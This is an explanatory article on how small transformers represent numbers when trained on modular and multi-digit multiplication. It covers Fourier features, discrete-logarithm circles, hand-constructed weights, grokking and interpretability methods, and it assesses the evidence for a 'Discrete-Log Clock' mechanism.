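# How transformers represent numbers for modular and multi-digit multiplication

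## Two kinds of multiplication and how a transformer receives numbers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list, and returns a score for every token that could come next. Researchers who want to know what a transformer computes internally often train small ones on arithmetic, because the data are easy to generate and the right answers are known. Multiplication is one of the harder tasks they choose, and its two versions, modular and multi-digit, look alike on paper but pose quite different problems.

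In modular multiplication, every number is a single token, and the answer is the remainder when a·b is divided by a fixed modulus. With modulus 113, for example, 12 · 34 = 408, which leaves a remainder of 69. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on this task. The input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the model's output scores at the equals sign determine its answer. Excluding 0, there are 112 × 112 = 12,544 such problems, and Nguyen trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the token for 12 indicates that it is one less than 13 or twice 6, so the model has to learn any structure among the numbers during training.

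In multi-digit multiplication the tokens are digits, and the network writes out the exact product one digit at a time. The number 8331 is given as the tokens 8, 3, 3 and 1, and each digit's position determines whether it counts thousands, hundreds, tens or units. The shorthand 4×4 means that both numbers have four digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) used 80,800 training problems, roughly one in a thousand of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

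### From tokens to scores

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a form that suits this kind of study. The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (128 of them in Nguyen's network) that training adjusts. The embedding starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The hidden state at a position is the value of that total at a given depth. After the last layer, another linear map, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, per candidate token, and the network outputs the token with the highest logit. The two 3s in 8331 have the same embedding, so designers usually add a position encoding to distinguish tokens by their position.

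Layers come in two types. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the positions up to the current one, all non-negative and adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of linearly transformed hidden states:

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight on it, and W is a matrix that the head applies at every position. The other type of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It consists of a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map. In Nguyen's network the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

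The bend matters because a weighted average alone can't multiply two digits. Suppose a head puts fixed weights α and 1 − α on digits a and b. Its output is α·A + (1 − α)·B, where A depends only on a and B only on b, so any number a linear map computes from it has the form f(a) + g(b), whatever the embedding. For any function of that form, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the product, these sums are 1 and 0, so the product can't have that form.

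An MLP can get around this by approximating the square of the sum, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². Since a² and b² each depend on only one digit, the embeddings can supply them for subtraction, which leaves 2ab. With enough ReLU units, the MLP can compute the square exactly for all nineteen values that a sum of two digits can take.

The argument that attention cannot multiply assumes fixed weights, but real attention weights depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a transformer without MLPs, the logits are a linear function of the tokens only when the attention pattern is held fixed. If the weights depend on a and the vectors they multiply depend on b, the head multiplies a function of a by a function of b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes trained transformers that rely on this.

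### Columns and carries

School multiplication supplies the vocabulary for the multi-digit task. Number the digits from the units up, so that 8331 has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3, a₃ = 8 and 5015 has b₀ = 5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0, b₃ = 5. A partial product is the product of one digit of the first number and one digit of the second, aᵢbⱼ. It belongs to column i + j, because tens times hundreds make thousands. Bai and colleagues then define the rest as follows:

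- column sum: sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k
- running sum: ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before (and r₋₁ = 0)
- output digit: cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10
- next carry: rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋, the running sum without its last digit

For 8331 × 5015 this gives:

| Column k | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
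| 1 | 1·1 + 3·5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1·0 + 3·1 + 3·5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1·5 + 3·0 + 3·1 + 8·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3·5 + 3·0 + 8·1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3·5 + 8·0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the digits spell 41779965.

An output digit depends on every partial product in its own column and in all the columns below it. For example, if the tens column had passed on a carry of 2 instead of 1, the hundreds and thousands digits would both be 0 instead of 9, and the ten-thousands digit would be 8 instead of 7. Carries can also have two digits. In 9999 × 9999, the running sum of the thousands column reaches 350, so the carry is 35. The running sum ĉₖ combines all these contributions into one number, which is enough to determine the digit and the carry without going back to the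 lower columns.

Carries go from lower digits to higher ones, so Bai and colleagues write all numbers with the units digit first. In their data, the example starts with 1338*5105 and ends with 56997714.

### Numbers on circles

An embedding could encode a digit in many ways, but trained networks often use Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the number at some period. The pair cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10) places the digits 0 to 9 on a circle, 36 degrees apart, with 9 next to 0. The pair cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5) goes round twice as fast, so digits that differ by 5, such as 3 and 8, land on the same point. Parity, (−1)ⁿ, is the wave of period 2, which is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Parity and the period-5 circle together are enough to identify every digit. Bai and colleagues use these five coordinates and a constant to describe the digits inside their networks. Ten such waves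 can reproduce any ten values exactly, so a Fourier description is informative only when a few waves account for most of the variation in the values.

A circle is useful because it turns addition into rotation. On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their angles add to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12. The full turn is the carry, which the final angle doesn't record. This circle is therefore a good code for an output digit, but it doesn't provide the carry that the next column needs.

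Modular addition needs no carrying, and the method works there by itself. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Its embedding places each number a on several circles at once, as pairs cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa) with wₖ = 2πk/113. In their main network, five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) carry most of the energy in the representation, and these are called its key frequencies. The attention and MLP layers multiply sines and cosines and combine them by the identities cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb), which is equivalent to rotating one point by the other's angle. The unembedding then gives each candidate c a logit close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), all of which equal 1 when c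 is the right remainder. A single circle would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. With five circles, a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one circle scores much lower on another.

This bears on multiplication because, for a prime modulus, multiplying numbers amounts to adding certain exponents, their discrete logarithms.

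But some networks add modulo a prime without rotation. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention weights on addition modulo 59. It put the numbers on circles, took the midpoint between the two inputs' points, and used its ReLU units to recover the answer from the direction of that midpoint. When they isolated one circle at a time, the midpoint formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the rotation formula about 75%. Because both algorithms can use the same circular embedding, finding circles in a network doesn't show how it calculates.

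Networks trained on these tasks often show grokking, or delayed generalization: they learn the training examples early but do poorly on unseen ones for a long time, then improve rather suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). In Nguyen's run on multiplication modulo 113, the training loss was near zero by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the test loss fell sharply only between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues found that the change in their addition network was partly gradual. The rotation mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorized answers. Their networks did not grok without a penalty of this kind. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov produced grokking without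 one, using a simpler two-layer network and a different loss function, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

### How to tell what a network has learned

For multi-digit answers, exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every digit is right, while digit accuracy is the share of individual digits that are right. When Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 4×4 problems using only questions and answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products. It averaged about one and a half wrong digits per eight-digit answer, and these errors were spread across almost all the answers. Accuracy on the training problems was just as low, so the model was not in the phase before grokking, when a network has memorized its training set but does not yet generalize.

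To study a model's internal representations, researchers often start with a linear probe. They collect hidden states h from many problems and fit a vector w so that w·h comes as close as possible to some quantity, such as the running sum of column 3. If the fit holds up on new problems, the information is present in a form that a later layer could easily read, but this doesn't show that any later layer does read it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on language tasks in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise and useless for the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care about what the presence of information proves.

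Showing use takes an intervention. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one overwrites part of the network's internal state with the state from a different input and watches the output. The procedure takes three runs, which *PatchLens* (2026) sets out for lay readers. Applied to multiplication, it might go like this:

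1. Run 8331 × 5015 and save the hidden states.
2. Run 8331 × 5016, whose product ends in 6 instead of 5.
3. Run 8331 × 5016 again, but with one hidden state from the first run in place of its own. A natural choice is the prediction slot of the units digit, meaning the token position from whose hidden state the network predicts that digit.

If the answer now ends in 5, the transplanted state carried what separates the two problems. If nothing changes, the relevant information sits elsewhere.

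Nanda and colleagues also used a blunter intervention, removing single frequencies from the logits of their addition network. The loss rose markedly only when they removed one of the five key frequencies. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. These results are much better evidence for the rotation account than the circles in the embedding are.

A researcher can also write the weights by hand instead of training them, as Gromov did for modular addition. Each hidden unit in his network adds a cosine of n to a cosine of m and squares the result. The cross term 2·cos x·cos y equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), so the square contains a wave in n + m along with several unwanted ones. With a suitable choice of random phases, the unwanted waves nearly cancel across a wide layer. Such a construction proves that the architecture can do the task, but not that training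 will find such weights. Gromov checked this separately, and his trained weights came close to the formula. The lack of a construction doesn't show that the architecture can't learn a task, since the same architecture learned modular multiplication even though he had no formula for it.

Multi-digit multiplication can also be tested for length generalization, which means correct answers on numbers longer than any in training. A network that trained on 80,800 problems and solves new 4×4 problems hasn't merely memorized the answers, since its training covered only about a thousandth of the possible pairs. But it may still use a separate procedure for each of its eight output columns. A 5×5 product has ten columns, so correct answers on 5×5 problems would be evidence of a general rule for columns. Modular multiplication has no equivalent test because the modulus fixes the set of numbers in advance,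 so a trained network can only be tested on pairs left out of its training.

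## Constructed weights that multiply by adding discrete logarithms

Gromov's 2023 formula gave weights for addition modulo p but not for multiplication. Gromov and three co-authors supplied a formula for multiplication in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024). They relabel the numbers so that multiplying them becomes adding, and then reuse the addition network almost unchanged.

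### Relabelling the numbers

Starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 7 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again, so the powers of 3 reach every nonzero remainder once before they repeat. A number with this property is called a primitive root, or generator, and every prime modulus has at least one. The primitive roots modulo 7 are 3 and 5. The number 2 isn't one because its powers cycle through 1, 2 and 4 and never reach 3, 5 or 6.

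The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so 4·5 ≡ 3⁴·3⁵ = 3⁹ (mod 7). The powers repeat every six steps, so only the exponent's remainder modulo 6 matters. That remainder is 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 20 = 2·7 + 6.

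The nonzero residues modulo a prime p form a cycle of length p − 1 under multiplication, so their discrete logarithms satisfy log(ab) = log a + log b modulo p − 1. Nguyen notes that relabelling by logarithms turns the multiplication table modulo 113 into the addition table modulo 112.

Nobody knows an efficient general way to compute discrete logarithms modulo very large primes. A network with 112 number tokens avoids this problem because it stores a separate embedding for each token, and it can store a function of log a as easily as a function of a.

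The numbers can now go on a circle in the order of their logarithms. Modulo 7, the steps are 60 degrees, which puts 4 at 240 degrees and 5 at 300. Their angles add to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and the number at 180 degrees is 6. A multiplicative character is this position written as a complex number. The standard definition, which Ip (2018), in *Solving Shift Problems and the Hidden Coset Problem Using the Fourier Transform*, also uses, is

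χₖ(gˡ) = exp(2πikl/(p − 1)), for k = 0, 1, …, p − 2

where g is a primitive root and l is the logarithm. The real part is the cosine of 2πkl/(p − 1) and the imaginary part is the sine. The index k is the number of times the full set of residues goes round the circle. Every character satisfies χₖ(ab) = χₖ(a)χₖ(b), and by convention χₖ(0) = 0. A different primitive root gives the same characters with the indices in another order.

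### The weights

The constructed network has two layers and no attention. Its input is two one-hot vectors, one for a and one for b, each all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the number. Each hidden unit therefore adds one weight that depends on a to one that depends on b, then squares the sum. The output for each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

Of the N hidden units, Doshi and colleagues reserve one for the number zero. Each of the others has a frequency k and two random phases, ψ₁ and ψ₂. With θ = 2πk/(p − 1), the weights of such a unit are:

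- from the first number: C·cos(θ log a + ψ₁)
- from the second number: C·cos(θ log b + ψ₂)
- to the candidate answer: C·cos(θ log c + ψ₁ + ψ₂)

The constant C is the cube root of 2/(N − 1), which makes the right answer's score about 1. (The published formula has the exponent −1/3, but the derivation in the paper's appendix requires 1/3.) Replacing log a with 2 log a and log b with 3 log b makes the same construction compute a²b³, for example.

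To see why this multiplies, let u = θ log a + ψ₁ and v = θ log b + ψ₂, ignoring C for now.

1. The hidden unit computes (cos u + cos v)² = cos²u + cos²v + 2 cos u cos v.
2. Two identities, cos²u = ½ + ½ cos 2u and 2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), turn this into 1 + ½ cos 2u + ½ cos 2v + cos(u + v) + cos(u − v). The useful part is cos(u + v), which equals cos(θ(log a + log b) + ψ₁ + ψ₂).
3. The output weight multiplies everything by cos(θ log c + ψ₁ + ψ₂). The useful part then becomes ½ cos(θ(log a + log b − log c)), where the phases have cancelled, plus ½ cos(θ(log a + log b + log c) + 2ψ₁ + 2ψ₂), where they haven't.
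4. The output layer adds up the units. If c = ab, the phase-free cosine is 1 in every unit. For any other nonzero c, its values over a complete set of p − 1 frequencies add up to zero.

For 4·5 modulo 7, the candidate 6 has logarithm 3, and 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 is a whole number of turns at every frequency. The candidate 2 has logarithm 2, and 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 is one step more than a whole turn. Its cosines over the six frequencies are 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add to zero.

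Multiplying out gives eight terms per unit besides the phase-free cosine, and each keeps some combination of the phases, such as ψ₁ − ψ₂ or 2ψ₁. Because the phases are random, these terms are positive in some units and negative in others, so their total grows only like the square root of the number of units, while the useful total grows in proportion to that number. With 500 hidden units, the leftover terms typically come to about 0.09, compared with a score of 1 for the right answer.

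Once a layer has the full set of frequencies, widening it only adds more copies of them with different phases, which improves the cancellation. Gromov found that his addition weights also work with ReLU in place of squaring, though they need a wider layer to reach 100% accuracy.

Zero doesn't fit this scheme. No power of 3 is 0 modulo 7, so zero has no logarithm and no place on the circle. The reserved hidden unit has weight 1 from the number 0 in either input, weight 0 from every other number, and an output weight of 1 to the answer 0. The other units have weight 0 from the number 0. If exactly one input is 0, the reserved unit gives the answer 0 a score of 1. The other units still receive a cosine from the nonzero input, but every term they send to the output has a random phase, so the remaining answers score close to zero. If both inputs are 0, the reserved unit squares 1 + 1 and gives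 a score of 4. (Doshi and colleagues put it at 1, but the answer is the same either way.)

The construction proves that one squaring layer is enough for modular multiplication. Doshi and colleagues also report that networks they trained on multiplication modulo 97 ended up with similar periodic weights.

### Which functions training can find

The formula works because the two numbers meet only in a sum. With one-hot inputs, the input weights can hold any function of a and any function of b, and the output weights can undo a relabelling of the answer. Doshi and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis about training: standard networks reach 100% test accuracy on functions of the form

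h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) mod p

The weak version covers two-layer networks, and the strong version also covers other standard architectures, including transformers without pretraining. Multiplication fits if g₁ and g₂ are the discrete logarithm and h is the exponential that reverses it. The fit isn't exact, because logarithms add modulo p − 1 instead of p, and zero needs separate treatment.

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 5,000 on half of all pairs. They took three polynomials of the required form and added one small term to each, which took it out of that form. All twelve networks fitted their training pairs perfectly, but their accuracy on the other pairs differed:

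| Polynomial | Fits the form | Test accuracy, modulo 97 | Test accuracy, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | yes | 100% | 100% |
| (4a + b²)³ + ab | no | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | yes | 100% | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | no | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | yes | 100% | 100% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | no | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The 72% accuracy fits poorly with a sharp division into learnable and unlearnable functions, since guessing would get about 1%. The failures modulo 23 are weaker evidence than those modulo 97, because half of the modulo 23 table is only about 265 pairs.

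Gromov's weights for functions of this kind use the simplest formula, which works only if h is invertible. For (a + b)², they reach only about 50% accuracy because most squares have two roots and the formula gives only one. The three outer powers in the table are not invertible modulo 97 either, yet the trained networks got every pair right.

Transformers show a similar pattern. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer models on arithmetic modulo 97 and saw grokking on a² + b², a² ± b, a³ ± 2b and ab + a + b. The last of these equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so it is multiplication with shifted labels. Their models did poorly on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, which don't separate like this. Power and colleagues give a harder example, a³ + ab² + b. According to Gromov, neither transformers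 nor plain two-layer networks generalize on it, even when they train on more than 90% of the pairs.

Suitable weights can exist even when training fails to find them. Doshi and colleagues built a larger network from their formulas, with one multiplication network for each term of a polynomial and an addition network to combine the results. Between the two stages, a softmax function sharpens each intermediate answer until it is nearly one-hot. This network got every input pair right on three polynomials with three terms each, modulo both 97 and 23. One of them was 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³, which Doshi and colleagues say ordinary training can't learn. The constructed network has more stages than the two-layer networks that failed, so they aren't directly comparable, but Doshi and colleagues report that transformers and deeper networks also fail on such polynomials.

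The hypothesis remains unproved. It predicts only that training succeeds on functions that fit the form, and the claim that training fails on other functions relies on experiments like those above. Doshi and colleagues think a proof would need a proper classification of modular polynomials and a better understanding of which solutions training tends to produce.

In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on ab, a² + b, a + b² and a² + b² modulo 97. The networks grokked all four functions, generalizing 3,700 to 7,500 training steps after they fit the training pairs. But all four functions fit the form, so these runs don't test the claim about failures.

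### Why a wave in the logarithm looks like noise

The waves in such weights are hard to see when the numbers are in their ordinary order. For example, modulo 7, the character with k = 3 is +1 for numbers with an even logarithm and −1 for those with an odd one. In logarithm order (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), its signs alternate (+ − + − + −). In number order (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), they are + + − + − −, with no obvious period.

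The additive Fourier transform measures how much of each ordinary wave a function contains. At frequency m it is

χ̂(m) = Σₓ χ(x) exp(2πimx/p)

where x runs over all residues. For this character the cosine parts cancel, so only the sines matter. At m = 1, the sines for x = 1 to 6 are 0.782, 0.975, 0.434, −0.434, −0.975 and −0.782. Multiplying them by the signs + + − + − − and adding gives 2.646, which is √7. The other frequencies give:

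| Frequency m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed sines | 0 | 2.646 | 2.646 | −2.646 | 2.646 | −2.646 | −2.646 |

A function that is a single wave when the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm has no peak in its spectrum when they are in their usual order, because every nonzero frequency has the same magnitude.

This happens for every prime and every character except the constant one, k = 0. Ip derives it from the fact that multiplying all the numbers by m shifts each of them log m steps along the cycle, which changes a wave's phase but not its magnitude. In symbols, χ̂(m) = χ̂(1)/χ(m), and χ(m) has magnitude 1.

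The sum χ̂(1) is called a Gauss sum, and its magnitude is √p. By Parseval's theorem, the squared magnitudes at all frequencies add up to p times the sum of |χ(x)|², for a total of p(p − 1). Frequency 0 contributes nothing and the other p − 1 frequencies contribute equally, so each of them has a squared magnitude of p.

Network weights are real numbers, so they contain cosines and sines of the logarithm instead of complex characters. The spectrum of a single cosine can be uneven, but the combined energy of a cosine and its matching sine is again the same at every nonzero frequency.

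The whole multiplication table has a similar Fourier transform. When Kam and colleagues write each answer as the point exp(2πiab/p) on the ordinary circle and take the transform in a and b together, its magnitude is 1/p for every pair of frequencies.

They study networks that represent each of the inputs a and b by one complex number and raise weighted sums of these two numbers to a fixed power n. The output of such a network is a sum of at most n + 1 products, each a function of a times a function of b. The table exp(2πiab/p) needs p such products, so a network with small n can't produce it, whatever the embedding. In their experiments modulo 97, with learned embeddings and powers from 2 to 6, the networks learned 38 of 39 tasks, all except ab.

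But the obstacle comes from how the answers are written. If the target were χ₁(ab), it would take only the single product χ₁(a)χ₁(b), which squaring could supply.

The choice of order therefore affects what researchers find when they inspect a trained network. Furuta and colleagues used numerical order and reported that multiplication needs all frequencies. Nguyen attributes such findings to the wrong choice of waves. Doshi and colleagues sorted their weights by discrete logarithm before taking the transform, so Nguyen is mistaken in saying that they made the same choice.

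## What networks trained to multiply modulo a prime learn

Furuta and colleagues found that multiplication needs all frequencies by training one-layer transformers modulo 97 on 30% of all pairs. They took the Fourier transform of the embeddings with the numbers in their usual order. The embeddings for addition had a few tall peaks, while those for multiplication had about the same strength at all 48 frequencies, with stronger cosines than sines. The pattern was much the same modulo 59 and 113.

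### A flat spectrum and a hint of addition

One of the two measures Furuta and colleagues tracked during training is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. On addition it fell as test accuracy rose, but on multiplication it stayed at 1.0 throughout. A network that stores a few waves in the discrete logarithm would give this result, because each such wave spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. But a random embedding would give the same result, so the measure can't be used to distinguish a trained multiplication network from an untrained one.

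The other measure compares the cosine and the sine at each frequency, and it did change on multiplication, where the cosines became dominant. Discrete logarithms may explain this. An ordinary cosine has the same value at a and −a, while a sine has opposite values. Going from a to −a adds half a cycle to the logarithm, which is 48 steps modulo 97. A logarithmic wave with an even index has the same value after that shift, so it consists entirely of ordinary cosines. A wave with an odd index changes sign, so it consists entirely of sines. The cosines could therefore dominate because the network's main frequencies in log order were mostly even. The number 0 may also contribute, since an embedding that sets 0 apart from all other numbers adds a cosine at every frequency and no sine. Sorting the embeddings by logarithm would show which explanation is right.

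Transfer experiments by Furuta and colleagues make multiplication look much closer to addition. They took a network that had learned one operation, froze part of it, and trained the rest on another operation. Freezing the embedding from either addition or multiplication hindered learning the other. But when they froze the attention and MLP layers and trained only the embedding and unembedding, the layers from either operation helped with the other.

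The successful transfers between addition and multiplication make sense if the middle layers of both networks add angles. Such layers would work no matter which number each angle represents or whether the circle has 97 points or 96. The test is noisy, though. Frozen layers from a subtraction network failed even when the new task was also subtraction, so a failed transfer proves little, but the successful transfers are stronger evidence.

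Training tends to produce a circular embedding, but networks can learn multiplication without one. They did so when Furuta and colleagues gave them a random embedding and kept it fixed. That embedding has 128 coordinates for 97 numbers, so the numbers' vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, and a linear map can extract any function of the number from them, including a wave in its logarithm. An embedding learned from addition is a worse starting point than a random one because only a few of the ordinary waves are strong in it, and building a wave in the logarithm requires all of them.

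### Sorting the numbers by logarithm

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic their trained weights were in log order. The network had 500 hidden units and trained on half of all pairs modulo 97. For each hidden unit they took the Fourier transform F of the sorted weights and computed the inverse participation ratio:

Σ|Fₖ|⁴ / (Σ|Fₖ|²)²

This measure equals 1 if one frequency has all the energy and 1/n if n frequencies share it equally. Its average over the network rose steadily during training, although test accuracy stayed low for a long time and then jumped.

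The ratio describes each hidden unit separately, so it doesn't measure how many frequencies the network uses. Five hundred units with clean waves could together cover every frequency or only four.

Nguyen counted the frequencies in a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime. The network has the same architecture as the one Nanda and colleagues used for addition modulo 113, with one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The training settings, including the weight decay and the 40,000 epochs, are also the same, except for the task and the removal of 0. After grokking between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, the network got every test problem right.

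Nguyen then analyzed the finished network twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once sorted by logarithm to base 3:

| Measure | Usual order | Log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
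| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies have the same strength and approaches 1 when one frequency has all the strength. A key frequency here is one with more than five times the median strength. In log order, the four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56.

The network probably keeps nearly all of its embedding energy in the four peak frequencies, even though its Gini coefficient is only 0.579 and four equal peaks with nothing else would give 0.93. The coefficient is calculated from amplitudes, while energy is proportional to their squares. Four equal peaks, each about 24 times as high as a flat background, would give a coefficient of 0.58 and hold about 98% of the energy. The effective number of frequencies would be 4.2, close to the 4.1 that Nguyen measured.

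### From embedding to answer

Nguyen calls the algorithm the Discrete-Log Clock, after the name Zhong and colleagues gave the rotation method for addition. For example, in 12 · 34 ≡ 69 (mod 113), the base-3 logarithms of 12 and 34 are 25 and 17. They add to 42, which is the logarithm of 69.

**Embedding.** Each of the 128 coordinates, read across all the numbers in log order, is roughly a sine wave at one of the key frequencies. A single number's embedding looks like noise because it contains just one point from each of these waves. The four frequencies divide up the numbers differently:

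| Frequency | Distinct points on the circle | Numbers at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 47 | 112 | 1 |
| 56 | 2 | 56 |

Frequency 56 takes only two values, +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones, so it doesn't form a circle. The numbers with even logarithms are the squares modulo 113, because an even power of 3 is the square of another power of 3. This frequency can therefore only separate squares from non-squares.

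The attention heads move the waves for both inputs to the equals sign. Nguyen describes this step in the least detail and doesn't explain what the individual heads do or how their weights depend on the inputs.

**MLP.** Attention and the MLP together approximate the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each key frequency, using the same identities as in addition. At frequency 8, one step in the logarithm is about 25.7 degrees. This puts 12 at 283 degrees and 34 at 77, which add to a full turn, and their modular product, 69, is at 0 degrees. Nguyen also plotted how strongly single neurons respond to every pair of inputs, with log a on one axis and log b on the other. The plots show diagonal stripes along which log a + log b is constant, so these neurons respond mainly to the sum.

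**Readout.** The unembedding holds matching waves for every candidate c. The score of a candidate is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkΔ/112), with Δ = log a + log b − log c

where k runs over the key frequencies and Aₖ is the strength of each. For the right answer, Δ is 0 and every cosine is 1.

### How close the wrong answers come

Nguyen argues that the four cosines partly cancel for every wrong answer, but doesn't calculate by how much. Suppose that all four strengths are 1. The right answer then scores 4, and for 12 · 34 some of the other candidates score as follows:

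| Candidate | Steps from 69 in the logarithm | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 47 | k = 56 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 56 and 83 | 2 | 0.975 | 0.623 | 0.532 | 1 | 3.130 |
| 25 and 91 | 12 | 0.223 | 0.623 | 0.975 | 1 | 2.821 |
| 98 and 112 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 2.707 |
| 44 | 56 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 and 94 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.901 | −0.875 | −1 | 0.020 |

No wrong answer scores above 3.130. The highest-scoring wrong answers are two steps from the right answer in the logarithm, so they are the right answer multiplied or divided by 9. The numbers next to 69 in ordinary order, 68 and 70, score only −0.95 and −1.59. The gaps between scores are the same for every other problem, because the score depends only on Δ.

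Frequency 56 takes only two values, but it widens the smallest gap between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's from 0.23 to 0.87. Without it, the right answer would score 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 55 steps away, would score 2.770. Their logarithms have the opposite parity to the right answer's, so frequency 56 lowers their score to 1.770. The smallest gap is then to the candidates two steps away. Frequency 56 doesn't separate these from the right answer because they have the same parity. Frequencies 8 and 47 produce nearly all of the 0.87 gap.

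The network can distinguish a number from its negative only because one of its four key frequencies, 47, is odd. The other three are even, so they give the same value to c and −c, such as 69 and 44. All four frequencies are whole numbers, and 56 is a multiple of both 8 and 2, so Nguyen is wrong to call them incommensurate, which means having no common measure.

These gaps are for waves of equal strength, and Nguyen doesn't give the actual strengths. A network with a weak wave at frequency 47, for example, would do worse on negatives. Increasing all the strengths by the same factor widens every gap without changing which answer scores highest.

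The trained transformer uses only four frequencies, whereas the constructed weights use all of them so that the useful cosines cancel exactly for every wrong nonzero answer. In the trained transformer, wrong answers can score quite high, as long as the right one scores higher.

### How far to trust the Discrete-Log Clock

The peaks and stripes show that the network contains waves in the logarithm, but they are only correlational evidence that it uses those waves to multiply. Nguyen reports no experiment that removes a frequency or replaces a hidden state, so the evidence is weaker than it is for addition, where Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies and found that the loss rose.

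Under the idealized readout, removing frequency 47 from the logits should leave c and −c tied, which would cut accuracy to about half. Removing frequency 56 should leave every answer right but shrink the smallest gap by about three quarters. The real network might do better if its weaker frequencies carry useful information.

Nguyen also doesn't show that the network rotates points, as the name suggests it does. The network could use the midpoint method instead, and Nguyen doesn't run the comparison Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the two. The diagonal stripes fit rotation, but a few example neurons aren't enough to rule out a mixture of methods.

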